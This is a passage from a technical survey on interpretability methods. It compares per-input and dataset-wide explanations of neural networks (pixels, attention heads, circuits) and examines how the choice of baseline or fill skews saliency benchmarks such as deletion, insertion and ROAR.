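The dataset therefore needs all three pixels. This is correct, since the model does use every pixel, but it explains very little and omits the fact that two pixels are enough for any one image. The per-input sets show this, but someone who saw only the explanation for (1,0,1) would not learn that the model sometimes uses pixel 2.

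### Pixels, heads and neurons

The same pixel can show a beak in one photograph and a leaf in another, so a single partition for the whole collection would probably keep something like the middle of the frame, where photographers tend to put their subject. The fixed central box that beat most of Chang and colleagues' maps at matching human-drawn outlines was such a partition, and its success reflects how people take photographs rather than how the network classifies them.

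In some datasets, a feature has the same position in every input, as income does in a table of loan applications. In the handwritten digits whose top left corner encodes the answer, a dataset-wide search would find that corner at once, and the result would be more useful than a separate map for each digit.

Attention heads, the units in a transformer that move information between positions in a text, resemble the columns of a table because each one is the same component for every input. Head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9) has the same weights for every text, so it makes sense to ask what it does across a dataset. But it may matter for some prompts and not others, or matter in different ways from prompt to prompt.

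Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often the same parts of a model recur across prompts. They used five language models and six tasks, such as addition and science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they scored the model's parts with a form of integrated gradients whose baseline is an altered prompt with a different answer, and kept the top 10%. The shared set for a task was the parts kept for at least half its prompts. When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks (the layers that process each position separately), the shared set covered a median of 88.6% of the parts kept for a prompt. When they were individual neurons, it covered 3.9%. Neurons are thus closer to pixels in that the important ones vary more from input to input, even though their weights are fixed too.

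A partition can work across a whole dataset simply because its parts matter for almost everything the model does, which makes the high figure for heads and blocks less impressive. Disabling a task's own shared set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the sets for other tasks, because all the sets contained largely the same feed-forward blocks.

### Path patching's early results

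In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested dataset-wide partitions on two small language models, including GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The model tends to complete this prompt with a number somewhat larger than N. To find the heads that use N, they replaced each head's activation in turn with its activation for a different N and measured how much the output changed. They then added heads to the kept set, starting with those that had the largest effect. Keeping two heads recovered 72.8% of the loss, and keeping eight recovered 98.0%.

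These prompts differ only in one number, so the result covers a very narrow behaviour. The dataset also determined which heads the analysis could find. Every replacement prompt contained a number, so a head that only recognises that a number is present would receive the same information as before and seem unimportant. Corrupting the input to head 5.6 with noise reduced the probability that the model would continue with a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, whereas replacing the number with another one only reduced it to 88.0%.

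Their other experiment used a two-layer transformer and 100,000 passages of web text. It concerned induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence as before. If "Nathan" has appeared in a text and the text now reads "N", the model predicts "athan". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and heads in the second layer use these marks to find what followed "N" last time and copy it. To test this, the researchers kept only the paths that the account needs and computed

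proportion explained = 1 − AUE(hypothesis) / AUE(nothing important)

where AUE is the average unexplained effect, here the average size of the change in loss on each token. They then added paths in stages.

| Paths kept | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also first-layer heads looking at their own token | 48.6% |
| Also matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Also repetition of earlier tokens whatever the context | 73.5% |

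The idea for the last stage came from looking at single texts. With path patching attribution, the per-input version of the method, the researchers averaged over many counterfactual inputs x' to compute

E [ L( f_S(x, x'), y ) − L( f(x), y ) ]

for each token, where y is the token that actually came next and L is the loss. In a newspaper article, the patched model did worse on names such as "Newport" that had already appeared. This suggested that one of the heads also makes any unusual earlier token more likely, even if the words before it don't match. The dataset average had shown only that the hypothesis was missing something.

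### Circuits for a single prompt

In language model research, a circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that accounts for some behaviour. It is the kept set of a partition of the model. Most work on circuits has averaged over a dataset built to exercise one skill, but an averaged circuit cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer to a particular medical question. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) therefore searched for circuits for individual prompts.

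Finding a circuit for a single prompt turned out to be harder than finding one for a whole dataset. One of Wu and Barez's tests used indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They limited each circuit to 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. A circuit found from one prompt recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on that prompt, while a single circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of its performance on the dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the difference to noisy gradients, which can give an irrelevant connection a high score on any one prompt. Averaging over a dataset reduces the effect of this noise.

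Their remedy is to write nine paraphrases of the prompt, score the connections separately on the original and each paraphrase, build a circuit from each set of scores, and keep whichever of the ten best reproduces the model's output on the original. On general-knowledge questions, circuits with 1.3% of the connections in a Llama model recovered about 60% of its behaviour. Circuits built from the original question alone needed about half of all the connections to do as well. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases was no better than using the original question alone.

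Wu and Barez keep the best of ten circuits and report its score on the same measure they used to choose it, so the score partly reflects luck. To check whether the circuits had anything in common, they compared those for one randomly chosen prompt with the dataset circuit. Each circuit had 500 connections, and 66 of these appeared in all of them. That is far more than chance would produce, but they checked only one prompt, and most of each circuit's connections were not among the 66.

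### When one input is too few

An explanation of one input can fit by accident, because there are 2¹⁴⁴ ways to divide 144 heads into a kept set and a replaced set, and a single prompt gives only one output to match. The explanation can also be trivial if the researcher may choose the units freely. If the units are directions in a layer's activation space, keeping the direction of the input's own activations is always enough to reproduce the output. Each input then gets its own unit, and the explanations don't show which units the network reuses across inputs. Pixels and heads avoid this second problem because they are fixed in advance.

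Causal scrubbing, the Redwood Research method of which path patching is a simpler special case, reveals another limit. In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis can specify what information a part carries, such as only whether a number is at least 3. If so, 5 and 8 are interchangeable for that part, and replacing its activation on an input with a 5 with its activation on an input with an 8 should not harm the model's performance. Inputs with the same value of this property form an equivalence class, and the method draws its replacements from within that class.

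In the three-pixel example, we could claim that only pixel 1 matters when pixel 3 is white. Under this claim, (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) are equivalent, so we can test it by swapping one for the other. But if the claim concerns a property that only (1,0,1) has, no other input is equivalent to it. The method then replaces the input with itself, so the output cannot change and the claim passes whether or not it is true. We could instead alter the property and check that the output changes, but a failure might then mean only that the altered activations were off-distribution.

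Some explanations of a single input can still be tested. The claim that pixels 1 and 3 are sufficient for (1,0,1) can fail, because the replacements for pixel 2 come from other inputs. The rival claim that pixels 1 and 2 are sufficient fails for half the replacements of pixel 3. More inputs are needed to test the general account of why pixels 1 and 3 are sufficient, which is that pixel 3 selects the pixel to copy.

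### When an average hides too much

A wrong partition can look right over a whole dataset because its errors cancel in the average. The average output of the three-pixel model is ½. If we keep any set of pixels and draw the rest from the dataset, the hybrid inputs are still random images, so the average output is still ½. A test that compares only the averages would give a perfect score to every kept set, including the empty one. The average unexplained effect avoids this error if it uses the size of each change, regardless of sign, which gives ¼ for any two pixels.

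Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that cancellation is sometimes useful. Someone looking for the parts of a model that store facts about animals might prompt it with questions about which of two animals is bigger. A general bias toward common words would also affect the answers. If half the prompts are instead about which animal is smaller, this bias favors the right answer as often as the wrong one, and comparing averages removes its effect. They still recommend measures without cancellation, because cancellation can also hide real errors.

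Using one partition for the whole dataset can hide rare mechanisms even when errors don't cancel. Suppose that pixel 3 is white in 99% of images. Keeping only pixel 1 for every input now changes the output about 1% of the time, so a researcher who tolerates errors of 1% would conclude that the model just copies pixel 1. On images where pixel 3 is black, keeping only pixel 1 gives the wrong output half the time. The largest unexplained effect on any input is a better measure than the average for someone concerned with rare failures, though it is hard to find by sampling.

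A dataset can also merge two common mechanisms into one partition. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this by mixing two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They limited each circuit to 5% of a Llama model's connections and scored it so that 1 means full recovery of the model's behaviour and 0 means none.

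| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task, so its scores did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms. But 15% of its connections appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A high score for a dataset-wide partition is therefore not evidence that the model processes all the inputs the same way.

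### A majority vote

The majority-vote example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows that even a partition that works perfectly on every input can be incomplete. Suppose five identical voters always agree. If we keep three and give the other two their votes from a different input, the three still win, so the unexplained effect is zero. Any of the ten sets of three does equally well.

If we instead replace those three votes and keep the other two, the output changes to that of the other input. The three parts therefore pass tests of whether they are sufficient and whether the model needs them, yet the explanation omits two parts that are exactly like them. Testing more inputs of the same kind will not reveal the omission, but it could matter on a new kind of input where the parts disagree and the two missing votes might decide the result.

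The size of the set also depends on the baseline. If the replaced parts cast no vote, instead of voting as they did on another input, the set needs only one part.

Real models also have many sufficient sets. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but each got every prompt right with all connections outside it set to zero.

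The researchers conclude that the task has no single mechanism in the model. Removing one circuit from the full model left nearly all of the other in place, yet accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly the rate expected from guessing between the two names, so the circuits are not simply independent copies. The search is designed to favour circuits whose removal does this kind of damage. It also adjusts them to work while the rest of the model is set to zero, a condition that never occurs in normal use, so a circuit that performs well alone may not show how the intact model does the task.

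Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, found a milder case without trying to avoid overlap. They speed up path patching by first discarding heads that respond similarly to the original and altered prompts. On a task of completing code documentation, the remaining heads performed better than the path patching circuit, even though some of that circuit's heads were missing. They conclude that a circuit found by path patching may be neither unique nor the smallest possible.

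### Dividing the dataset into groups

If different inputs in a dataset involve different mechanisms, and a partition for a single input shows too little, a natural compromise is to use one partition for each group of similar inputs. In the three-pixel example, we can group the images by the value of pixel 3. Keeping pixels 1 and 3 in one group and pixels 2 and 3 in the other gives no errors, and each partition still covers four different images.

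The groups are hard to find when nobody knows the switch. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt about indirect objects, then clustered the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on which of the two names came first. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they formed more clusters, which followed the sentence's wording. The researchers summarised each cluster with the circuit that was closest on average to the others.

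In both GPT-2 clusters, head 9.9 copied the name to the output, but it received different information from earlier heads. Those heads marked the right name as the second item in a pair when it came second, and relied on more general cues about sentence structure when it came first. A partition that lists only heads could fail to show this difference, because head 9.9 belongs in the kept set in both cases.

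Rai and colleagues tested how well circuits transfer within a task. They varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Only one of the two circuits did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

They then clustered the prompts by their scores for each connection. In the seven pairs where neither circuit carried over, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. In the other pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Within tasks, they also had to specify the number of clusters. Clustering thus seems to detect large differences in mechanism but not subtle ones.

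*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) is more pessimistic about dataset-wide circuits. It reports that different sentence templates for one task trigger different circuits, sometimes with almost no overlap. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, it concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find.

But two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a token-sequence copying task, some with rare tokens and others with common ones. The circuits differed, but they largely worked on one another's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the search with equally common tokens also produced different circuits, so some of the variation comes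 from the search rather than the inputs.

These findings can all be true, because replacing common words with rare ones may leave a mechanism unchanged, while reordering the names in a sentence may change it. Finding different circuits for two groups of inputs is not enough to show that the groups need separate partitions. Each circuit should also fail on the other group.

### Learning to choose the partition

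A further option is to train a second network, called a selector, that receives an input and predicts a partition for it. The selector learns from the whole dataset, but each explanation concerns one input. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method of this kind called L2X. The user decides how many features, k, each explanation may contain. The selector chooses k features, the method sets the others to zero, and another network tries to predict the model's output from what remains. Training adjusts the selector and this predictor together to maximise

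E [ Σ p_c(x) log g_c(x_S) ]

where p_c(x) is the model's probability for class c, x_S is the input with only the chosen features, g_c is the predictor's probability for that class, and the sum runs over the classes. The aim is to choose the features that carry the most information about the output.

Once trained, the selector explains an input in one pass, while LIME runs the original model thousands of times. The selector must also find rules that work across many inputs, which makes accidental fits less likely. One of the artificial datasets for L2X is a larger version of the three-pixel example. The value of feature 1 determines whether the label depends on features 2 to 5 or on features 6 to 9, so a good selector has to select different features for different inputs.

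A fixed k is awkward if some inputs need more features than others. INVASE (Yoon and colleagues, 2019) instead looks for the smallest sufficient set of features for each input. A set is sufficient if the labels have the same probabilities given those features as given the whole input, a definition that *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) also uses. *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* (Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian, 2021) adapts the approach to image classifiers by choosing the features with the largest causal effect on the output.

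Unlike a direct search, learned selectors can learn to encode predictions in their explanations, as the full title of *Have We Learned to Explain?* warns. The three-pixel model shows how this could happen in L2X. Suppose k = 1 and the selector returns pixel 1 when pixel 3 is white and pixel 2 when pixel 3 is black. The predictor will always be right if it answers 1 when it receives a white pixel and 0 otherwise. The training objective is then at its maximum, yet the explanations never include pixel 3, even though the selector used it to choose which pixel the predictor would see.

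The definition from Yoon and colleagues rules this out. Given only that pixel 1 is white, the output is 1 with probability ¾, but given the whole input (1,0,1), the output is certain to be 1, so pixel 1 alone is too small a set. To check a selector, we can train a separate predictor on randomly chosen sets of features, much as Frye and colleagues did to estimate conditional averages. That predictor cannot learn a code from the selector, so it would give ¾ for pixel 1 alone and show that the explanation was incomplete.

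## Whether benchmarks can tell which baseline is right

The separate predictor that detects an incomplete selector estimates conditional averages, so anyone who objects to conditional replacement can also object to its results. Most benchmarks for saliency maps also require choosing a replacement, because they check whether a map has found the right pixels by replacing those pixels and running the network again.

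### Deletion and insertion

Many of the scores in earlier sections came from two of these benchmarks, deletion and insertion. The deletion test works like this:

1. Rank the pixels of the explained input by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top pixels, for example the top 1%, with a fill such as black.
3. Run the network and record its output for the class.
4. Replace the next pixels as well, and continue until nothing of the photograph remains.
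5. Plot the output against the share of pixels replaced and measure the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the pixels that the output depends on highest, the curve falls early and the area under it is small. Insertion starts with an image that contains only the fill and restores the photograph's pixels from the highest-ranked down, so a large area is better.

Let r be the fill in the test, which need not match the baseline x' behind the map, and let Tₖ be the k highest-ranked pixels. The two scores are

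deletion = Σ f(h(x, r, N \ Tₖ))

insertion = Σ f(h(x, r, Tₖ))

where k runs from 1 to n. Dividing by n gives the average height of the curve.

The two-pixel example shows how the choice of r affects the deletion score. Here the model is x₁, the input is (1,1), and the dataset contains only the black image and the white image. The model uses only pixel 1, so a map that ranks pixel 1 first seems right. The table gives the deletion score for both rankings, and lower is better.

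| Fill | Pixel 1 removed first | Pixel 2 removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Marginal replacement | ½ + ½ = 1 | 1 + ½ = 1½ |
| Conditional replacement | 1 + ½ = 1½ | 1 + ½ = 1½ |
| White | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

With black or marginal replacement, the map that ranks pixel 1 first scores better. Conditional replacement restores the missing pixel from the remaining white one, so the two maps tie. A supporter of conditional replacement would call the tie correct, since both pixels carry the same information in this dataset. The test can't show which replacement is right, because whoever runs it has to choose one first.

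Deletion and insertion scores also depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. For the model x₁, a black baseline gave the attribution (1, 0) and baselines from the dataset gave (½, 0). Both attributions rank pixel 1 first, so they get the same score whatever fill is used.

### Which map wins for a linear model

For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, we can work out exactly which map wins. Replacing pixel i with the fill lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), whatever else is missing. The pixel that goes first lowers all n terms of the deletion score, the next one lowers n − 1 of them, and so on. The score is therefore lowest if the pixels go in decreasing order of

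wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

This is the integrated gradients score with r as the baseline. A map made with the same baseline as the test always gets the best possible score, so a test with a black fill can't show that black is the right baseline. BEE, the method from an earlier section, picks whichever baseline scores best on a test, so its choice can't show that a baseline is right either.

Picard and colleagues prove a related result for two fills. If the test replaces removed pixels with zero, the best maps rank pixels by wᵢxᵢ. For a linear model, these include the maps from integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, occlusion (which removes one pixel at a time and records the fall in output) and RISE. If the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, the noise in pixel i changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average. They conclude that the best maps then rank pixels by wᵢ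 alone. The plain gradient does this, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Suppose the weights are w = (3, 1), the input is x = (0.2, 0.9) and b = 0, so the output is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. Zeroing pixel 1 lowers the output by 0.6 and zeroing pixel 2 lowers it by 0.9, so pixel 2 should go first. Removing pixel 2 first gives a deletion score of 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, while removing pixel 1 first gives 0.9. Adding noise to pixel 1 changes the output by 1.5 on average, and adding it to pixel 2 changes the output by 0.5, which seems to favour removing pixel 1 first.

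But the noise raises the output, and in the deletion test the lowest total is best. Removing pixel 1 first gives 3.0 + 3.5 = 6.5, and removing pixel 2 first gives 2.0 + 3.5 = 5.5. By the definition in the paper's appendix, the better map is therefore the one that puts the pixel with the smaller weight first in the removal order, which is the reverse of the proposition. The last step of the proof uses the order that maximises the sum where it needs the one that minimises it. With positive weights, the claim holds if the test scores the size of each change and ignores its direction, and the two fills then do disagree about this input.

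The broader conclusion survives without that change to the scoring. In their experiments, Picard and colleagues replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. The average replacement is then ½, so for a linear model the noise works like a mid-grey fill. With the input (0.2, 0.9), both fills favour removing pixel 2 first. With (0.4, 0.9) they disagree:

| Fill | Pixel 1 removed first | Pixel 2 removed first |
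|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 |
| Uniform noise, on average | 2.4 + 2.0 = 4.4 | 1.7 + 2.0 = 3.7 |

Picard and colleagues add that, for a linear model, whichever map is best for deletion is also best for insertion with the same fill.

### Eleven fills and 20,000 explanations

Real networks are not linear, so the effect of the fill on the ranking of methods has to be tested by experiment. Picard and colleagues made about 14,000 explanations for a ResNet50 network, using more than a dozen attribution methods, and scored them with 11 fills. Five of the fills were plain colours: black, a random colour, the average colour of the photograph, and the mean and median colours of the dataset. Two were random noise. Two shuffled the pixels, one across the whole picture and the other within a small area. The last two treated the picture as a sum of waves and scrambled either the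 waves' strengths or their positions.

The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly from one fill to another. The same happened when Picard and colleagues scored another 6,000 explanations for a vision transformer with nine fills. A developer who wanted a particular method to win could therefore look for a fill that favoured it.

Insertion seemed more reliable. For ResNet50, its ranking of the methods hardly depended on the fill, although the theory for linear models gives no reason to expect this. To find the cause, Picard and colleagues used the network's own features to measure how far each hybrid image was from the nearest real image. About 80% of the insertion score came from hybrids far from any real image, whereas most of the deletion score came from hybrids close to one.

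The likely reason is that the two curves are high over different kinds of images. In deletion, the output is high while the photograph is almost complete, and soon falls. In insertion, the output can recover once a small part of the photograph has returned, and the curve then stays high over many images that are still mostly fill. Picard and colleagues think that insertion favours maps that bring the network back to familiar images in as few steps as possible. If so, the insertion rankings agree across fills because they all reflect how quickly a map does this, which isn't quite what the test is meant to measure. A distance has no natural cut-off for "far", so the contrast between the two tests is more informative than the figure of 80%. For the vision transformer, insertion rankings also varied more with the fill.

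The blank images at the end of the deletion curve and the start of the insertion curve are also a problem, because ResNet50V2 confidently assigned most of them to particular classes, as an earlier section described. If the fill looks to the model like the class being explained, the deletion curve may never fall to zero, however good the map is. If it looks like another class, the output may fall because the fill added evidence for that other class.

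Picard and colleagues wanted a fill that removes information and keeps the image close to the data. None of the fixed fills did both. The more a fill lowered the network's class scores, the further it moved the image from the data. These two measures may partly overlap, because a network can give low scores to an image that is unlike its training images, even if much of the original content is still there. Their own zero-feature baseline balanced the two goals better, but a test that used it as the fill would again favour maps made with it.

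### Twelve baselines for one method

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) changed the baseline used to compute the attribution map. Their method, ERIG, moves from the baseline to the photograph in small steps, as integrated gradients does. At each step it divides the change in output among the pixels, giving more to those with large squared gradients. A temperature setting controls how unequal the division is.

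They tried 12 baselines on two networks, EVA-02 (a transformer) and ResNet101. The table shows results for six of the baselines. Overlap measures how well the highlighted area matches an outline people drew around the object. Higher is better for both measures.

| Baseline | EVA-02, insertion | EVA-02, overlap | ResNet101, insertion | ResNet101, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.591 | 0.132 | 0.489 | 0.162 |
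| White | 0.587 | 0.121 | 0.492 | 0.157 |
| Dataset mean | 0.591 | 0.123 | 0.490 | 0.156 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.032 | 0.457 | 0.158 |
| Blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.097 | 0.478 | 0.154 |

The plain colours gave nearly the same results as black on both networks. The effects of the other baselines depended on the network. Uniform noise raised the insertion score and lowered the overlap on EVA-02, but did the reverse on ResNet101. Gaussian noise cut the overlap by three-quarters on EVA-02 but hardly changed it on ResNet101. A random colour scored about as well as black on most measures, but on ResNet101 it made the maps about 100 times more sensitive to small changes in the photograph.

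On EVA-02, uniform noise is the best of the 12 baselines by insertion, and black is the best by overlap. On ResNet101, white beats uniform noise by insertion but not by overlap. These figures therefore don't identify a generally best baseline, even on a single measure. The close agreement among plain colours is reassuring for anyone using ERIG with a black image, but it may not extend to integrated gradients. ERIG leaves out the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which in integrated gradients automatically gives a black pixel a score of zero against a black baseline.

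These results don't conflict with those of Picard and colleagues, who compared many methods. Myana and colleagues argue that their comparison of ERIG with other methods is still fair because all the methods use the same baseline. But that baseline may suit some methods better than others, and they did not repeat the comparison with a different one.

### Subtracting one test from the other

If a poor fill distorts deletion and insertion in the same way, subtracting one from the other might cancel the distortion. Blücher and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the symmetric relevance gain:

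gain = insertion − deletion

If the map ranks the pixels at random, both tests feed the network random mixtures of photograph and fill, so the average gain is close to zero whatever the fill. A positive gain therefore shows that the ranking is better than chance.

Picard and colleagues report that the measure ranked six attribution methods fairly consistently in the original study. When they repeated the test with 12 methods and ten fills, they found the measure as unstable as the tests it combines. They suggest that the original study used only fills that remove little information. A defender of the measure could reply that the stronger fills also produce strange images, so the fills may cause the instability, not the measure.

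The linear model shows why subtraction can't remove the problem entirely. For a given fill, the same ranking is best for both insertion and deletion, so it is also best for their difference. Changing the fill from black to grey changes the best ranking for all three.

### Training a new network after removal

A fall in output may mean that the removed pixels mattered, or only that the network has never seen an image with holes in it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues set out to separate the two in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

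1. Make a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other shares.

The new network sees the fill throughout its training, so it can learn to ignore the fill. If its accuracy still falls, the removed pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image doesn't contain. In an experiment on artificial data, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed, which is when removal reached the informative ones.

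The test requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each combination of method and share of pixels removed, to average out random variation between training runs. At that rate, testing ten methods at five shares would take 250 networks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) cites this computation as the reason for running the test only on CIFAR-10. Removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients left accuracy unchanged. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations were much better at finding pixels whose removal lowered accuracy.

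Integrated gradients may do badly here partly because its maps often mark scattered pixels. When a single pixel is removed, its neighbours still show roughly what colour it was, and a retrained network can learn to use them. If a map marks whole regions, the test removes the neighbours too. In the same experiment, another method scored higher after its maps were smoothed, although smoothing adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test called ROAD.

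Redundant features are a more basic difficulty, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. In the two-pixel example, we can remove pixel 1 from every image and train a new network on pixel 2, and it will be right every time. The same is true if we remove pixel 2 and train on pixel 1. The test therefore gives the same score to a map that marks pixel 1 and a map that marks pixel 2, even if the model under study is x₁, which ignores pixel 2. Retraining has the same effect here as conditional replacement, because in both cases the remaining pixel supplies the missing one's information.

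The outline of the removed area can also reveal the class. A new network trained on the altered images can learn to recognise a goldfinch-shaped hole, so a map that marks the bird very precisely can get a poor score.

*GANMEX* (2020) raises the main objection to ROAR, which is that it measures a series of new networks, so we learn more about which features matter in the dataset than about the network we wanted to explain. The paper still uses ROAR to compare baselines for questions of the form "why this class and not that one?". Its own baselines, which a GAN generates as counterfactual images of the other class, did better than an all-zero baseline and expected gradients. Given the paper's objection, this suggests only that the GAN baselines are good at finding what distinguishes two classes.

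### Whether a map can justify the wrong class

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, keep the original network and add a second requirement. The usual tests check whether the marked pixels are enough to produce the network's answer. Passing them is weak evidence if the same method can also find pixels that produce a different answer. For one photograph, a network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. A "frog" mask for the same photograph raised the average probability of "frog" on the insertion test to about 0.71.

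They borrow two terms from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove a false one. (This completeness has nothing to do with the property that attributions sum to f(x) − f(x').) The method makes a map for each class a. If f(x, a) is the network's probability for that class and g(x, a) is the average probability on the insertion test, then

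completeness = the smaller of g(x, a) / f(x, a) and 1

soundness = the smaller of f(x, a) / g(x, a) and 1

They set lower limits on the probabilities so that very unlikely classes don't dominate. For each photograph, they take the worst value over all classes, then average these values over the photographs.

In one example, the network gave a photograph probabilities of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". With little smoothing, the masks averaged 0.70 and 0.29. Completeness was perfect, but soundness for "desktop computer" was only about 0.13 / 0.29 = 0.45. With more smoothing, the masks averaged 0.65 and 0.15, much closer to the network's probabilities.

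Gupta and colleagues also compared two versions of their search for masks, one that filled the rest of the picture from random training images and one that filled it with grey. They tested the masks on 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

| Map | Insertion with grey fill (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with random images | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
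| Same search, less smoothing | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Search with grey | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| A blob in the centre | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The insertion test and the completeness and soundness scores based on it all used a grey fill. This should have favoured the mask search that also filled with grey, yet the search that filled with random images did clearly better on all three. Because this result goes against the advantage of a matching fill, it is stronger evidence than most benchmark results about baselines. However, the best fill for a mask search may not be the best baseline for integrated gradients or Shapley values.

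The last two rows give reason to doubt the ordinary tests. Random scores did better on deletion than the search with random images. A blob in the middle of every photograph, which doesn't depend on the network at all, matched that search on insertion. Gupta and colleagues explain this by the position of objects in the photographs.

Soundness also has weaknesses, since a method can score well by returning the same mask for every class. A mask for "desk" is unlikely to make the network predict anything else. One earlier method does this and gets 0.84 for soundness. Gupta and colleagues suggest also checking completeness for the classes that the network did not predict, which detects this.

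It is also debatable whether a mask is always wrong when it raises the network's confidence in another class. If a photograph shows a desk with a computer on it, the network may well become more confident about the computer when the desk is removed. The mask would then reflect the network's behavior correctly but still get a worse soundness score. All these scores also depend on a grey fill, so someone who thinks that grey misleads the network has no reason to accept them.

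### Choosing the fill that disturbs the model least

If no fill is neutral, researchers could still choose one by a fixed rule before comparing any maps. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that read documents such as forms and receipts. These models take in words, their positions, the page layout and an image of the page, and each kind of input needs its own fill.

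The researchers list several candidates for each kind of input and try every combination. For each combination, they replace a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the words and image patches, repeat this three times, and measure how well the model still does its task. They choose the candidates that lower performance least. For LayoutLMv3, these were a mean-coloured image, the model's mask symbol for words, and a vector of zeros for positions.

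Their reasoning is that every fill removes the information in the pixels or words it replaces, so if one fill lowers performance more than another, the extra loss probably comes from the strangeness of the input. This is sensible when the candidates are a few constants, but it fails if some fills leave information behind. A slightly blurred copy of the page would barely lower performance, and the original page wouldn't lower it at all. A generative model that repaints the snow around the husky would also pass easily. The rule therefore needs a separate check that the fill removes information, which is the other half of the balance that Picard and colleagues looked for.

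Saifullah and colleagues then used the chosen fills to compare 13 attribution methods on eight datasets and four models. Occlusion scored best on the measures of whether a map reflects the model's behaviour. Methods based on simple gradients, which use no fill, mostly ranked near the bottom. Occlusion may be the best method for these models, but the comparison gave it an advantage because they used the same fills to make the maps and to test them. Occlusion also replaces groups of neighbouring words or patches with the fill and records the change in output, which is nearly what the tests do.

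### Networks with a known rule

The problem of the fill would disappear if we knew the right explanation and could compare the maps with it directly. Two earlier experiments tried this and reached opposite results. Conditional replacement did better on Frye and colleagues' artificial outliers, where the right answer came from the design of the data. Marginal replacement did better on Janzing and colleagues' linear models, where the right answer came from the model's formula. In each experiment, the choice of right answer favoured one kind of replacement before anyone had computed a score.

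Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a test in which data and model agree more closely. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels, with white objects at random places on a black background. An image may contain the letter A or B, a large box and a small box, which makes 12 possible combinations. They labelled the images by a rule, trained a network on them, and checked its accuracy on new images of each combination. Because some images differ in only one object, they could confirm which objects change the network's answer.

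Under one simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. Under one of the complex rules, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. A map succeeds if more than half of its total attribution falls on the objects that matter for that image.

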